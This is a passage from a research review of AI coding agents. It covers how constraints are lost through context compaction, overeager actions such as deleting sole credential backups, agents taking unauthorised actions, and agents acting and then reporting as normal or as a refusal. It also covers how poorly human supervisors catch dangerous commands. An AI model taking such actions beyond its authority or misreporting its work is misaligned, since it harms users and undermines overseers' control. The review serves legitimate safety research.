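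Wu and colleagues also made five of the 20 requests faulty by having the assistant ask for data it didn't need. On the faulty requests, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on the correct ones, and 78.8% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0%. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that people become less willing to grant access when an agent makes mistakes.

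A simpler explanation is that participants may just have refused to share data that looked irrelevant, since the comparison is between two kinds of request, not between people's choices before and after they caught an error. There were also only five faulty requests against 15 correct ones, which gave people fewer chances to choose "always share" even once. That could explain some of the difference in "always share", though it makes the rise in "never share" more notable. Many participants missed the errors. When they wrongly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time.

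The researchers then built a model to predict these decisions, giving OpenAI's o3-mini the user's earlier choices, some background about the user, and recommendations based on people who had chosen similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests, so if only those were automated, the user would still have to decide the other three quarters.

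The 85.1% should be compared with the 69% that a program would have scored by always answering "allow", since users chose "allow" in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data. Without any record of a user's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly below that baseline. Including the user's choices from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

The model would have approved 15.2% of the data sharing that users refused (the miss rate) and refused 14.8% of the sharing that they approved (the false alarm rate). In 1,000 decisions with the same mix of approvals and refusals, it would share about 47 pieces of data against the user's wishes and withhold about 103 that the user would have shared. It did particularly badly on some sensitive data, with 59.1% accuracy for payment details.

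The test also excluded every "ask me next time" answer, which made up more than half of the answers to the correct requests. The model therefore had to predict only the choices people were already firm about. A deployed version would also have to recognise when people are undecided.

Even a system that copied a user's choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes, including oversharing. Salerno and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that learn from approvals in daily use. People who click "allow" repeatedly may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to make the same choice for them later.

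### Forecasts of specific actions

The most direct way to measure how well people predict agents is to ask them what an agent will do next and compare their answers with what it does. Few researchers have done anything close to this, and there seems to be no published study of people predicting a language-model agent's individual tool calls.

The closest test with real users concerns which agent they would prefer. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes software that replays part of a recorded coding session with different agents, using a simulated version of the user to reply to them. Sixteen users of coding agents predicted how three agents would rank on the users' own sessions, then read the replays and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

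The participants' predictions were about as accurate as random guesses. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so guessing would match the final ranking for two or three of the 16 people and the first choice for about five. The participants' predictions matched the ranking for two people and the first choice for six. With so few people and replays of at most three turns, this doesn't prove that users know nothing about the agents they use. But the participants were predicting performance on their own work, where they should have had an advantage.

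*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which people forecast individual actions in a much simpler setting. Participants watched a character move around a small grid, seeing three complete examples of its behaviour and the start of a fourth, and then predicted its next five actions. A human player controlled some of the characters and a scripted program controlled others.

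A similar experiment with coding agents would be straightforward. Before each run, users could predict whether the agent will delete anything, contact a server or edit files outside the project, and say how sure they are. The harness already logs every tool call, so researchers could score the predictions automatically.

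## Laboratory tests: do agents keep the instructions they were given?

Laboratory tests show that in long sessions, agents often break instructions that users expect them to follow, such as an instruction not to touch a folder. This happens mainly because the instruction is no longer in the agent's context when it becomes relevant.

### How a ban disappears

Suppose a user asks an agent to move an online shop to a new payment library and adds, "Don't change anything in the legacy folder." At first, the agent finds old payment code in that folder and leaves it alone. Over the next few hours it reads dozens of files and runs the tests repeatedly, and its context fills up.

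The harness then compacts the context. The summary records that the shop is moving to the new library, that 14 of 17 files are finished, and that the remaining test failures come from old code in the legacy folder. All of this is true and useful, but the summary omits the ban on editing that folder. The agent resumes from the summary and edits the folder to fix the failures. It is still pursuing the user's goal, and its context contains no reason to stop.

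In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this failure with an email inbox, following a reported case in which an agent deleted a user's messages. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted prompt to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 sessions.

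The summary left out the ban in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the ban (8%). When the researchers repeated the ban in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

Losing the ban therefore explains most of the deletions. The scripted message may explain some of the others, because an agent could read "continue" as permission and had received no such message before compaction.

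### What agents do once the rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar comparison with seven models and nine tasks. In each session the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that it would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. For example, an agent told not to email anyone outside the company was later asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen recorded which tool call the agent chose but did not run the call.

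With the rule in the full context, no agent broke it in 189 runs. After the context was compacted into a summary once, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three other models judged whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule, and Chen used the majority verdict. None of the 18 summaries that kept the rule led to a violation, compared with 40% of the 63 that lost it. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so an agent that loses a rule behaves roughly as if it had never received one.

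Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not reading private keys. Models learn in training to refuse many requests that would break general norms, so they don't depend on a reminder, but training can't teach them that one user wants a particular folder left alone.

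Chen deliberately used short summaries, which were more likely to lose the rule. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

The model that writes the summary can matter as much as the model that acts on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, all three models Chen tested as agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs. But when GLM-5.1 worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. The agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate was 93% when DeepSeek acted and 33% when Claude did, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and the agent doesn't.

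In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) either kept the limits on the agent's authority in the summaries or deliberately left them out. The study therefore measures the effect of an omission, not how often summaries omit the limits. Five models worked on simulated jobs, such as restoring a failed production system. Partway through, a forbidden action became available, but the agent could still finish the job in a permitted way. The researchers counted a loss of control only when an unauthorised action took effect in the simulation.

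Across ten kinds of job, with added time pressure, agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were missing and in none of 250 when they were intact. The researchers then tested four of the ten jobs with three different contexts, using 100 runs for each context. Agents never lost control when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits, but they lost control in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them. That figure is high partly because the researchers picked jobs with high failure rates. When the limits were missing, the rates for all ten jobs ranged from 20% to 100%.

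In the production job, the faulty summary still included the goal of restoring the system and the earlier version that could be used to do it. It left out that the agent had to wait for the release owner's approval, and the agent restored the earlier version without asking.

Results from six other jobs were less clear-cut. When a forbidden action was available, agents broke their limits in 165 of 300 runs with the limits missing from the context, and in 28 of 300 with every limit present. Keeping a rule in the context clearly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

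### Which instructions compaction drops

Those experiments used rules that the researchers had written. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined what real users had asked of coding agents. They used a language model to list the 269 constraints that users had given before compaction in 44 recorded sessions, each with at least one compaction. The constraints included what the user wanted built. Another model then checked whether each one appeared in the next summary.

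The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how to work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which describe what to leave alone. The overall loss was 19%, or 24.5% according to a second judging model. Only about 51 constraints were lost, so the category rates are rough, but the gap between feature requirements and the other two categories is large.

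One likely reason is that the summary is meant to help the agent continue the task. The agent needs the requirements to work out its next step, but it can write a sensible list of next steps without mentioning a ban. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, whereas it needs a rule only to continue correctly. Ying and colleagues point out that people and models naturally describe progress in positive terms: what is done, what remains and what to do next.

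Another reason may be repetition. A feature requirement tends to reappear in the plans, code and test results that the summariser processes, while a ban that the agent obeys leaves almost no trace, since an untouched folder produces no output. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a constraint made it more likely to survive. They also saw agents restate a constraint as they worked in some real coding runs, which gave the summariser another chance to include it.

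Salle and colleagues also emphasise that an agent can recover much of what it forgets by rereading its own files. This explains why losing a feature requirement often does little harm, but not why the summary keeps it. It also helps explain why developers might overlook the problem. On three long benchmarks, the scores of two leading models barely changed when the researchers made them compact their context more often, because the agents' work stayed on disk, unlike the rules, which existed only in the context.

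In one of these benchmarks, agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and no deriving the new version from the old one. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely reappears. The summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

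But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in their context, so these losses did not cause the cheating.

### Why estimates of the loss differ so much

Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of constraints, while Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% on ConPACT, their main set of tests. The results differ because the two studies tested different things in different ways.

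ConPACT tested 15 constraints, adding each one to 50 long histories of three types: ordinary chats, agents using tools, and web research. In the standard test, a constraint appeared once, in the first user message, and about 100,000 tokens followed. Several compactors then shortened the histories. One kept only the last five turns and another deleted words it scored as unimportant. Both lost practically every constraint. Among the models that wrote summaries instead, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the test. Because results varied so much, the average of 17% is a poor guide to how many constraints any particular agent will keep.

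The standard test was also a hard one. Most compactors kept more constraints when these came later in the history. Retention reached about 90% in 10,000-token histories from tool-using agents, but fell as the histories grew, because the summaries stayed about the same length. The chats were the most artificial histories. Each combined about 128 separate conversations, so the first message had little to do with the last. On average, compactors kept only 1.1% of the constraints in the chats, compared with 11.6% in the histories of tool-using agents.

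The two studies define constraints differently, which explains a little of the gap. Salle and colleagues counted feature requirements, which made up 36% of their constraints, while Wang and colleagues excluded them. Without feature requirements, the retention rate Salle and colleagues found would fall from 81% to about 74%.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for changes), using the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, so the artificial placement of constraints in the other tests is not the main reason they were lost.

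The summarising model may matter most. On the program-rebuilding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept about 83% of the three rules, omitting 0.51 rules on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex's kept about 9%, omitting 2.73 on average. That difference is as large as the one between the two studies, although some of it may reflect how often each model compacted. The real user sessions came from Claude Code, while most of the compactors in ConPACT used open-weight models.

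Nobody has varied all these factors together, so no single rate applies to every session. But the ban on the legacy folder would be at particular risk because the user stated it once, at the start of a long job.

### Deletion or fading attention

Some researchers think agents also stop following instructions that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that agents mainly stop following bans. The study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application and, in its second turn, read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were bans, such as one on bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the agent had to write a detailed report on the fault. The harness never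 compacted the context, so the rules stayed in it throughout.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage explains the difference through attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its context than to others. As text accumulates, the file of rules receives less weight. The model keeps including the incident number because each reply that contains one gives it a recent example to copy, whereas obeying a ban leaves no such example.

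The evidence for this is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Only four of the 12 models had results for individual rules, and one, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in just 2 of 363 trials. In the other three, most of the decline came from breaking the ban on bullet points, while compliance with most of the other bans stayed at 90% or above. Some requirements failed too. Even at turn 5, Qwen 3.5 ended its reports with a required phrase less than half the time.

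Gamage also acknowledges that once an agent has used bullet points, it may copy its own earlier replies. That would produce a similar decline even if attention to the rule never changed. The experiment measured the agents' output, not their attention.

Another result suggests that the rule-breaking isn't simply due to a longer context. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context made two other models break more rules. When Gamage replaced these descriptions with slightly longer neutral ones, most of the effect disappeared in one model and all of it in the other.

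Chen's experiment best separates the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens included it. When given a short summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. Violations returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the summary. Nothing else in the summary changed, so the missing rule must have caused the difference. The experiments on the inbox and the simulated jobs support the same conclusion.

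| Experiment | Rule in the full context | Rule in the summary | Rule missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox, Wang and colleagues | 0% of 100 sessions | 8% of 25 | 37% of 75 |
| GLM-5.1, Chen | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Four simulated jobs, Ying and colleagues | 0% of 100 runs | 0% of 100 | 87% of 100 |

Chen's result at 5,900 tokens doesn't refute Gamage's, because Gamage's longest sessions reached about 35,000. The inbox experiment partly fills this gap. Its context grew to 100,000 tokens with the ban still in it, and the agent deleted nothing, although it had not yet received the message telling it to continue. So when agents break bans on consequential actions, the better-supported explanation is that the ban was deleted from the context. Fading attention may still cause some violations, particularly of rules that conflict with a model's usual style.

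A summary can also weaken information without deleting it. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using an agent that operated simulated apps and could always look up earlier information again. They measured how far its choice of next action shifted from the choices it made with the full history, with zero meaning no shift. The shift was 0.149 when the most recent events stayed in their original form, 0.233 when a summary replaced them, and 0.289 when they were missing, so the summary preserved only part of their influence. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of omitted details, distorted details, and details that the agent had but used badly.

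### Copying the rule into every new context

If deletion is the main cause of violations, the obvious remedy is to protect the rule from summarisation. In constraint pinning, the harness stores constraints separately and copies them word for word into the context after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens.

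Pinning didn't make agents refuse legitimate work either. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full history.

The harness first has to recognise which sentences are constraints. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraint to a list. The list captured between 90% and 95% of constraints across the three types of history. The researchers then tested whether agents would act on the list, using questions with two possible answers, one of which obeyed the constraint. Adding the list raised the share of obedient answers from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

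This extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a project file that the agent opened. The design describes adding constraints to the list but not removing them, so if the user later lifts the ban on the folder, the agent might have contradictory instructions. Neither method works for constraints the user never stated.

Pinning an instruction also can't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the ban was in the latest message. At least one of the summaries had reworded the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and a summary like that may make the agent more likely to delete emails despite the ban.

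Simpler measures help less. Labelling a constraint as important raised retention from 9% to 22% for one compactor and from 24% to 38% for another. Changing the summarisation prompt to ask that every constraint be preserved also helped, but retention in the long chats stayed below 40%.

It may be more useful to put the rule in text that compaction leaves unchanged. Some harnesses don't summarize the system message, which holds the agent's core instructions. When Chen put the rules there, compaction didn't increase violations. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user in conversation and by 33 points when they came from a tool's output. But users can't always edit the system message, and they would need to know which text their harness preserves.

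### Shortening without rewriting

Another approach is to shorten the context without having a model rewrite it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests that agents lose constraints because a model rewrites the context, not because the context gets shorter. It cites an experiment in which a harness replaced old tool outputs with placeholders, and the agent solved as many programming tasks as it did with summaries, at lower cost.

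That experiment measured whether agents solved tasks, not whether they kept constraints, and both methods left the original request in the context. Other results contradict the general claim. In ConPACT, keeping only the last five turns lost nearly every constraint, even though it involves no rewriting. In Chen's tests, cutting off the oldest text led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for summaries. A method that kept the oldest turn led to no violations, but the rule was always in that turn.

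Whether the ban stays in the agent's context depends on which text the harness removes. If the harness replaced the contents of old files and test results with placeholders, "Don't change anything in the legacy folder" would remain exactly as the user typed it. Tool outputs often take up much of a coding agent's context, so this could postpone summarisation for a long time. But the agent's own messages would still accumulate, and a long enough session would need a summary or another way to protect the ban.

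Compacting earlier is a less certain remedy. An agent loses fewer constraints when it compacts a shorter history, but it then compacts more often and could lose another constraint each time. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show whether compacting earlier would preserve more constraints over a whole session.

### Limits that don't depend on the context

The user could also have the harness or the operating system block changes to the legacy folder. Even if the agent forgot the ban and tried to edit the folder, the edit would fail. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals in a store that the agent can't modify, so that a bad summary can't change them.

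This works only for constraints that software can check. A rule can protect a folder, but it can't easily enforce "ask me if you're unsure what the old code is for". Instructions like that have to stay in the context, and the agent has to follow them.

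## Laboratory tests: do agents stay within the task and foresee its effects?

An agent that still has every instruction in its context can do damage, because users rarely list everything they want left alone. It may overreach by doing more than the user asked, or fail to foresee the effects of an action that looks reasonable. Users can reduce overreach by limiting the agent's permissions, but an action they would have approved can still have harmful effects that the agent didn't foresee.

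When an agent deletes a backup, for example, an outside observer can't always tell whether it ignored the limits of its task or didn't realise that the file was the only copy. Most tests record what the agent did, but not why.

### How researchers detect overreach

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which a harmless request gives the agent a chance to go beyond the task. In one, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two pieces of rubbish, two project files, and .env.old, which holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products in the test deleted the login details.

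The products were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Each has its own harness, so the researchers could run the same model in several harnesses. They tested 15 combinations of product and model in about 7,500 runs.

An action counts as overeager if the request does not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a file that the researchers marked as sensitive. The researchers logged the agent's commands and file operations and compared the files before and after each run. They then applied fixed rules, called traps, such as one that checks whether .env.old is missing at the end. A run counts as overeager if it triggers any trap. The researchers also tested each scenario with a cautious script and a reckless one, and kept the scenario only if the cautious script triggered fewer traps.

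Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, but they miss any harm that nobody anticipated. They can also flag harmless runs. Two people relabelled 50 runs, of which the rules had flagged 25. One person flagged 15 and the other 19. The researchers counted six of the rules' 25 flags as false alarms. All six came from one kind of scenario, in which files can change between being checked and being used. In a repeat of the experiment, 22 of Claude Code's 124 overeager runs came from that kind of scenario, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

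### Spelling out the limits

Qu and colleagues first tested whether telling the agent what it may do reduces overreach. They gave Claude Code 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that only one included a section headed "Scope of consent" in the request. Removing that section raised the overreach rate from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents apparently respected limits much better when the request stated them than when they had to infer them.

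The main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording of the request, the number of files and other features, gives this idea much weaker support. Runs with no stated limits had an overreach rate only 2.6 percentage points higher than runs with explicit limits for GLM-4.6, and 3.1 points higher for MiniMax-M2.7. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The smaller test's results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax runs without the consent section, the overreach rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

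Writing out the limits takes little effort and probably helps. But in the main set, agents with explicit limits still overreached in roughly 10% to 12% of runs.

### Whether the product or the model matters more

The same model behaved very differently in different products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
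| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Changing the product moved Sonnet's overreach rate by up to 26.6 percentage points, while the largest difference between two of these models in the same product was 15.9 points. Qu and colleagues attribute the pattern to permission policies, since OpenHands stops to ask before continuing and the other three products ran with permissive settings. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so its low overreach rate didn't come from doing less work.

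The average can mislead a user who wants an agent for a particular job, such as tidying old branches. OpenHands had the better overall figures, but in the repeat of the experiment it overreached in 10 of 50 clean-up runs, while Claude Code, with the same two models, did so in 4 of 50.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes the ranking look even less secure. It tested the same four products with five models and found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The product accounted for 56% of the variation between combinations, the model for 21%, and the particular pairing of the two for the remaining 23%.

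In the follow-up, OpenHands went from the lowest overreach rate to the highest, rising from 1.1% to 42.8% with Sonnet 4.6. A likely reason is that the follow-up counts more things as overreach. It flags a run if the agent triggers a trap or adds or removes any file unasked, so a leftover helper script counts as much as a deleted backup. The researchers acknowledge that this rule also flags changes the user would have accepted.

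On the 12 combinations that both studies tested, the average rate rose from 9.8% to 22.1%. *SNARE* gives no separate rate for deletions, so their contribution to the rise is unknown. But in its logs for 16 combinations, agents triggered traps in only about 2% to 6% of runs on average, which suggests that most of the 19.5% comes from added or removed files.

Other changes raised the rate too. The software chose more of the scenarios that had already triggered overreach, and it added pressure to the requests, such as a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away. One added phrase was "Feel free to clean up anything else", which many people would read as permission. Two models were also different versions.

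Both studies support the claim that the product matters a great deal, but their results differ on which product is safest. Seeing a model behave well in one product is therefore only weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

The kind of job may be a better guide to overreach. Of the 953 scenarios that at least three combinations attempted, 26 led to overreach in at least 80% of the combinations that tried them, and 291 led to none. Twelve of the 26 involved login details. In a related example, a user asked the agent to move an old database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 opened a file of live credentials and copied the live database's address into the new script, although a reference to the stored setting would have been enough. People who delegate this kind of job can reasonably expect overreach whichever agent they use, and can keep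 live credentials where the agent can't access them.

### Effects that appear later

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies the consequences that models miss when planning, using a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Six models wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks. The simulator then ran the plans step by step, tracking conditions that a recipe seldom mentions, such as whether a cutting board has touched raw meat.

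The researchers looked for latent failures, which are errors that don't stop the plan when they happen but spoil the result later, and found three kinds. In the most common kind, an effect spreads from one object to another. For example, a plan has the cook slice raw chicken on a board and then chop salad on the same board, which makes the salad unsafe even though every step worked. In the second kind, the plan omits a precondition that the instructions left unstated, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it. In the third, the plan neglects clean-up, ending with the dish served and the oven still on.

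Latent failures appeared in 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans and 56% of GPT-5.4's, with the other four models in between. Between 20% and 45% of each model's plans contained an irreversible latent failure, meaning one that no later step could undo. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures but not the most with irreversible ones. Fewer than half of its 56 affected plans included an irreversible failure, compared with 28 of Claude's 29.

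Agents usually correct their mistakes by looking at the result of each action, but this didn't help with latent failures. When GPT-5.4 received the simulator's response after every step, errors that block an action fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator reported no problem when contamination spread, and the extra steps gave contamination more chances to spread. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes a branch that a colleague's nightly build uses, the command succeeds and its output doesn't mention the build.

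Lu and colleagues got better results when they told the models to predict the effects of each step before committing to it and to check for hazards. The share of plans with latent failures fell from 56% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 29% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models also ran with more reasoning effort in this condition, which may explain part of the gain.

The prompt also named likely hazards, including the reused cutting board. When the researchers tested the prompt's parts separately on GPT-5.4, the instruction to keep track of objects had no effect on latent failures, but the hazard checks halved them. A user could write similar checks for a computer agent, but only for hazards they already know about.

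### From the kitchen to the computer

All three kinds of latent failure have equivalents in computer work. A password copied into a script spreads to everyone who downloads the project. A database change may depend on a backup that nobody mentioned. An agent may finish a test and leave a rented server running. Effects can also spread through storage, as when an agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS and also erased the backups on the same volume.

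The kitchen experiment shows that a model can write a plan in which every step works but the result is unsafe, so success messages are poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The percentages probably don't carry over to coding tasks. Depending on the model, 66% to 99% of the plans also contained elementary errors, such as picking up an egg with a full hand, and models have presumably had far more practice with code than with a kitchen described in symbols.

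The rates for computer work could be higher or lower than those in the kitchen tests. A coding agent can investigate before it acts, for example by searching for anything that uses a branch, whereas the kitchen models wrote most of their plans without being able to look around first. But the kitchen models received a full description of every object and action. A coding agent doesn't get a complete list of what depends on a shared server, and such a list may not exist.

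### Recognising when not to act

An agent could avoid both kinds of failure by stopping when something looks wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a failed tool, or two records that disagree. The agent passes the second task only if it refuses or asks for clarification.

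An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acted or always refused would therefore score zero, and one that chose at random would average at most 25%. The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

On average, the models went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back in 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at going ahead. Models that were good at one weren't necessarily good at the other, so a user can't infer from an agent's successes that it will hold back when it should.

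The models were best at stopping when they lacked a necessary tool, and worst when the evidence conflicted. In one task, a file was labeled as the approved 2024 version of a policy, but the official register gave 2025. The models were also no more careful when the task would change something than when it only required a report. Most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed do distinguish between these two kinds of task.

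Missing information explains few of these failures. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the sign in a tool's output and carried on. Losing an instruction from the context can't explain that. Sometimes a model mentioned the problem and still went ahead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, each noted that a required check was unavailable, then transferred $500.

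Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have held back by what it did and what it told the user:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| The agent took no forbidden action but never refused or asked | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead and reported the job as normal | 19.7% |
| The agent acted, then gave a message that amounted to a refusal | 2.6% |

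The last group, with 115 runs, is the most dangerous for a user who reads only the closing message. Of these runs, 98 came from tasks meant to change something, about 4% of the runs on such tasks. That rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

Some of these messages may be honest but come after the agent has already acted. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. "I can't complete this request" would then be true, but the traveller could still believe that the original booking exists. The harness's log of tool calls would show the cancellation.

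The test has some weaknesses. Language models generated the tasks, another model judged the agents' messages, and each agent attempted each task only once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, show a similar tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or reliable. *Just Do It!?* (2025) introduced the term "blind goal-directedness" for this. The researchers tested nine leading models on 90 tasks and found consistently high rates of it. Telling the agents to consider the context or reflect first helped only a little. In one failure, called execution-first bias, the agent concentrates on how to do something before considering whether to do it.

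Smaller models looked safer in that study, but only because they were less able to carry out the harmful steps. A low rate of harmful actions is therefore reassuring only if the agent can also do the work. The rate may rise when a more capable model replaces the old one.

### From emulated tools to working simulations

These tests have to let agents take damaging actions without hurting anyone. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaced the tools with a language model that wrote a plausible result for each tool call. An agent could "delete" a nonexistent database, and researchers could test a new tool without building it. But these invented results are weak evidence about consequences, because the model can leave out effects that the real action would have.

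Most newer tests use simulations in which an agent's actions take effect. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes several, including AppWorld, which executes an agent's code in nine simulated apps and then checks the database for unintended changes. If an agent deletes a record in such a test, a later step that needs the record can fail.

The EffectWorld simulation labels every tool by whether it calculates, reads, writes, or makes an irreversible change. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. Software can then replay a run and check whether the agent asked the user before each irreversible action. On the main test, a small open model deleted or sent something 94 times without asking, although its instructions told it to confirm these actions first.

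Training made the model much better at asking for confirmation before using familiar tools, but the improvement carried over only partly to an online shop with tools it had never seen. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model linked confirmation to particular tool names because the tools' labels were not shown to it. Real tools can carry similar labels under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, but these labels are only advisory and often do not reach the model.

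### What staged scenarios leave unknown

Researchers built most of these scenarios to give agents an opportunity to go wrong, so the results aren't failure rates for ordinary work. The ordinary rate also depends on how often such opportunities arise. Suppose an agent overreaches in 10% of the tasks that offer a chance to do so. In 1,000 tasks, it would overreach twice on average if one task in 50 offered a chance, and 20 times if one in five did. None of these tests measures how often such opportunities arise, which will vary between a personal project and a company's live systems.

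The rates from staged tests could also be too low for some kinds of work. Fixed traps miss unexpected harm, and the logs may not capture effects on remote systems. In the overreach tests, each run was limited to five or ten minutes, which leaves little time for the context to fill up or for an early misunderstanding to affect later steps.

Comparisons between conditions are usually more reliable than absolute rates, because the scenarios stay the same while one thing changes. Even so, the apparent benefit of stating the limits shrank from 17 points to 3 when the researchers varied other features of the task, and OpenHands went from the safest product to the least safe when the results were counted differently.

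Users could get a more relevant figure by planting a few traps in a copy of their own project and giving the agent their usual requests, but the figure would still be rough. Even if the agent never overreached in 50 independent runs, its true rate of overreach on those tasks could be as high as 6%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing the same result.

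## Experiments on people supervising agents

An agent that occasionally overreaches may still be safe to use if the person supervising it notices in time. Researchers have tested this by having people supervise an agent, arranging for something to go wrong, and counting how often the supervisors caught it. People usually missed a large share of the problems, and several designs that made supervision easier didn't help them catch more.

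### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic reported the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

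The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

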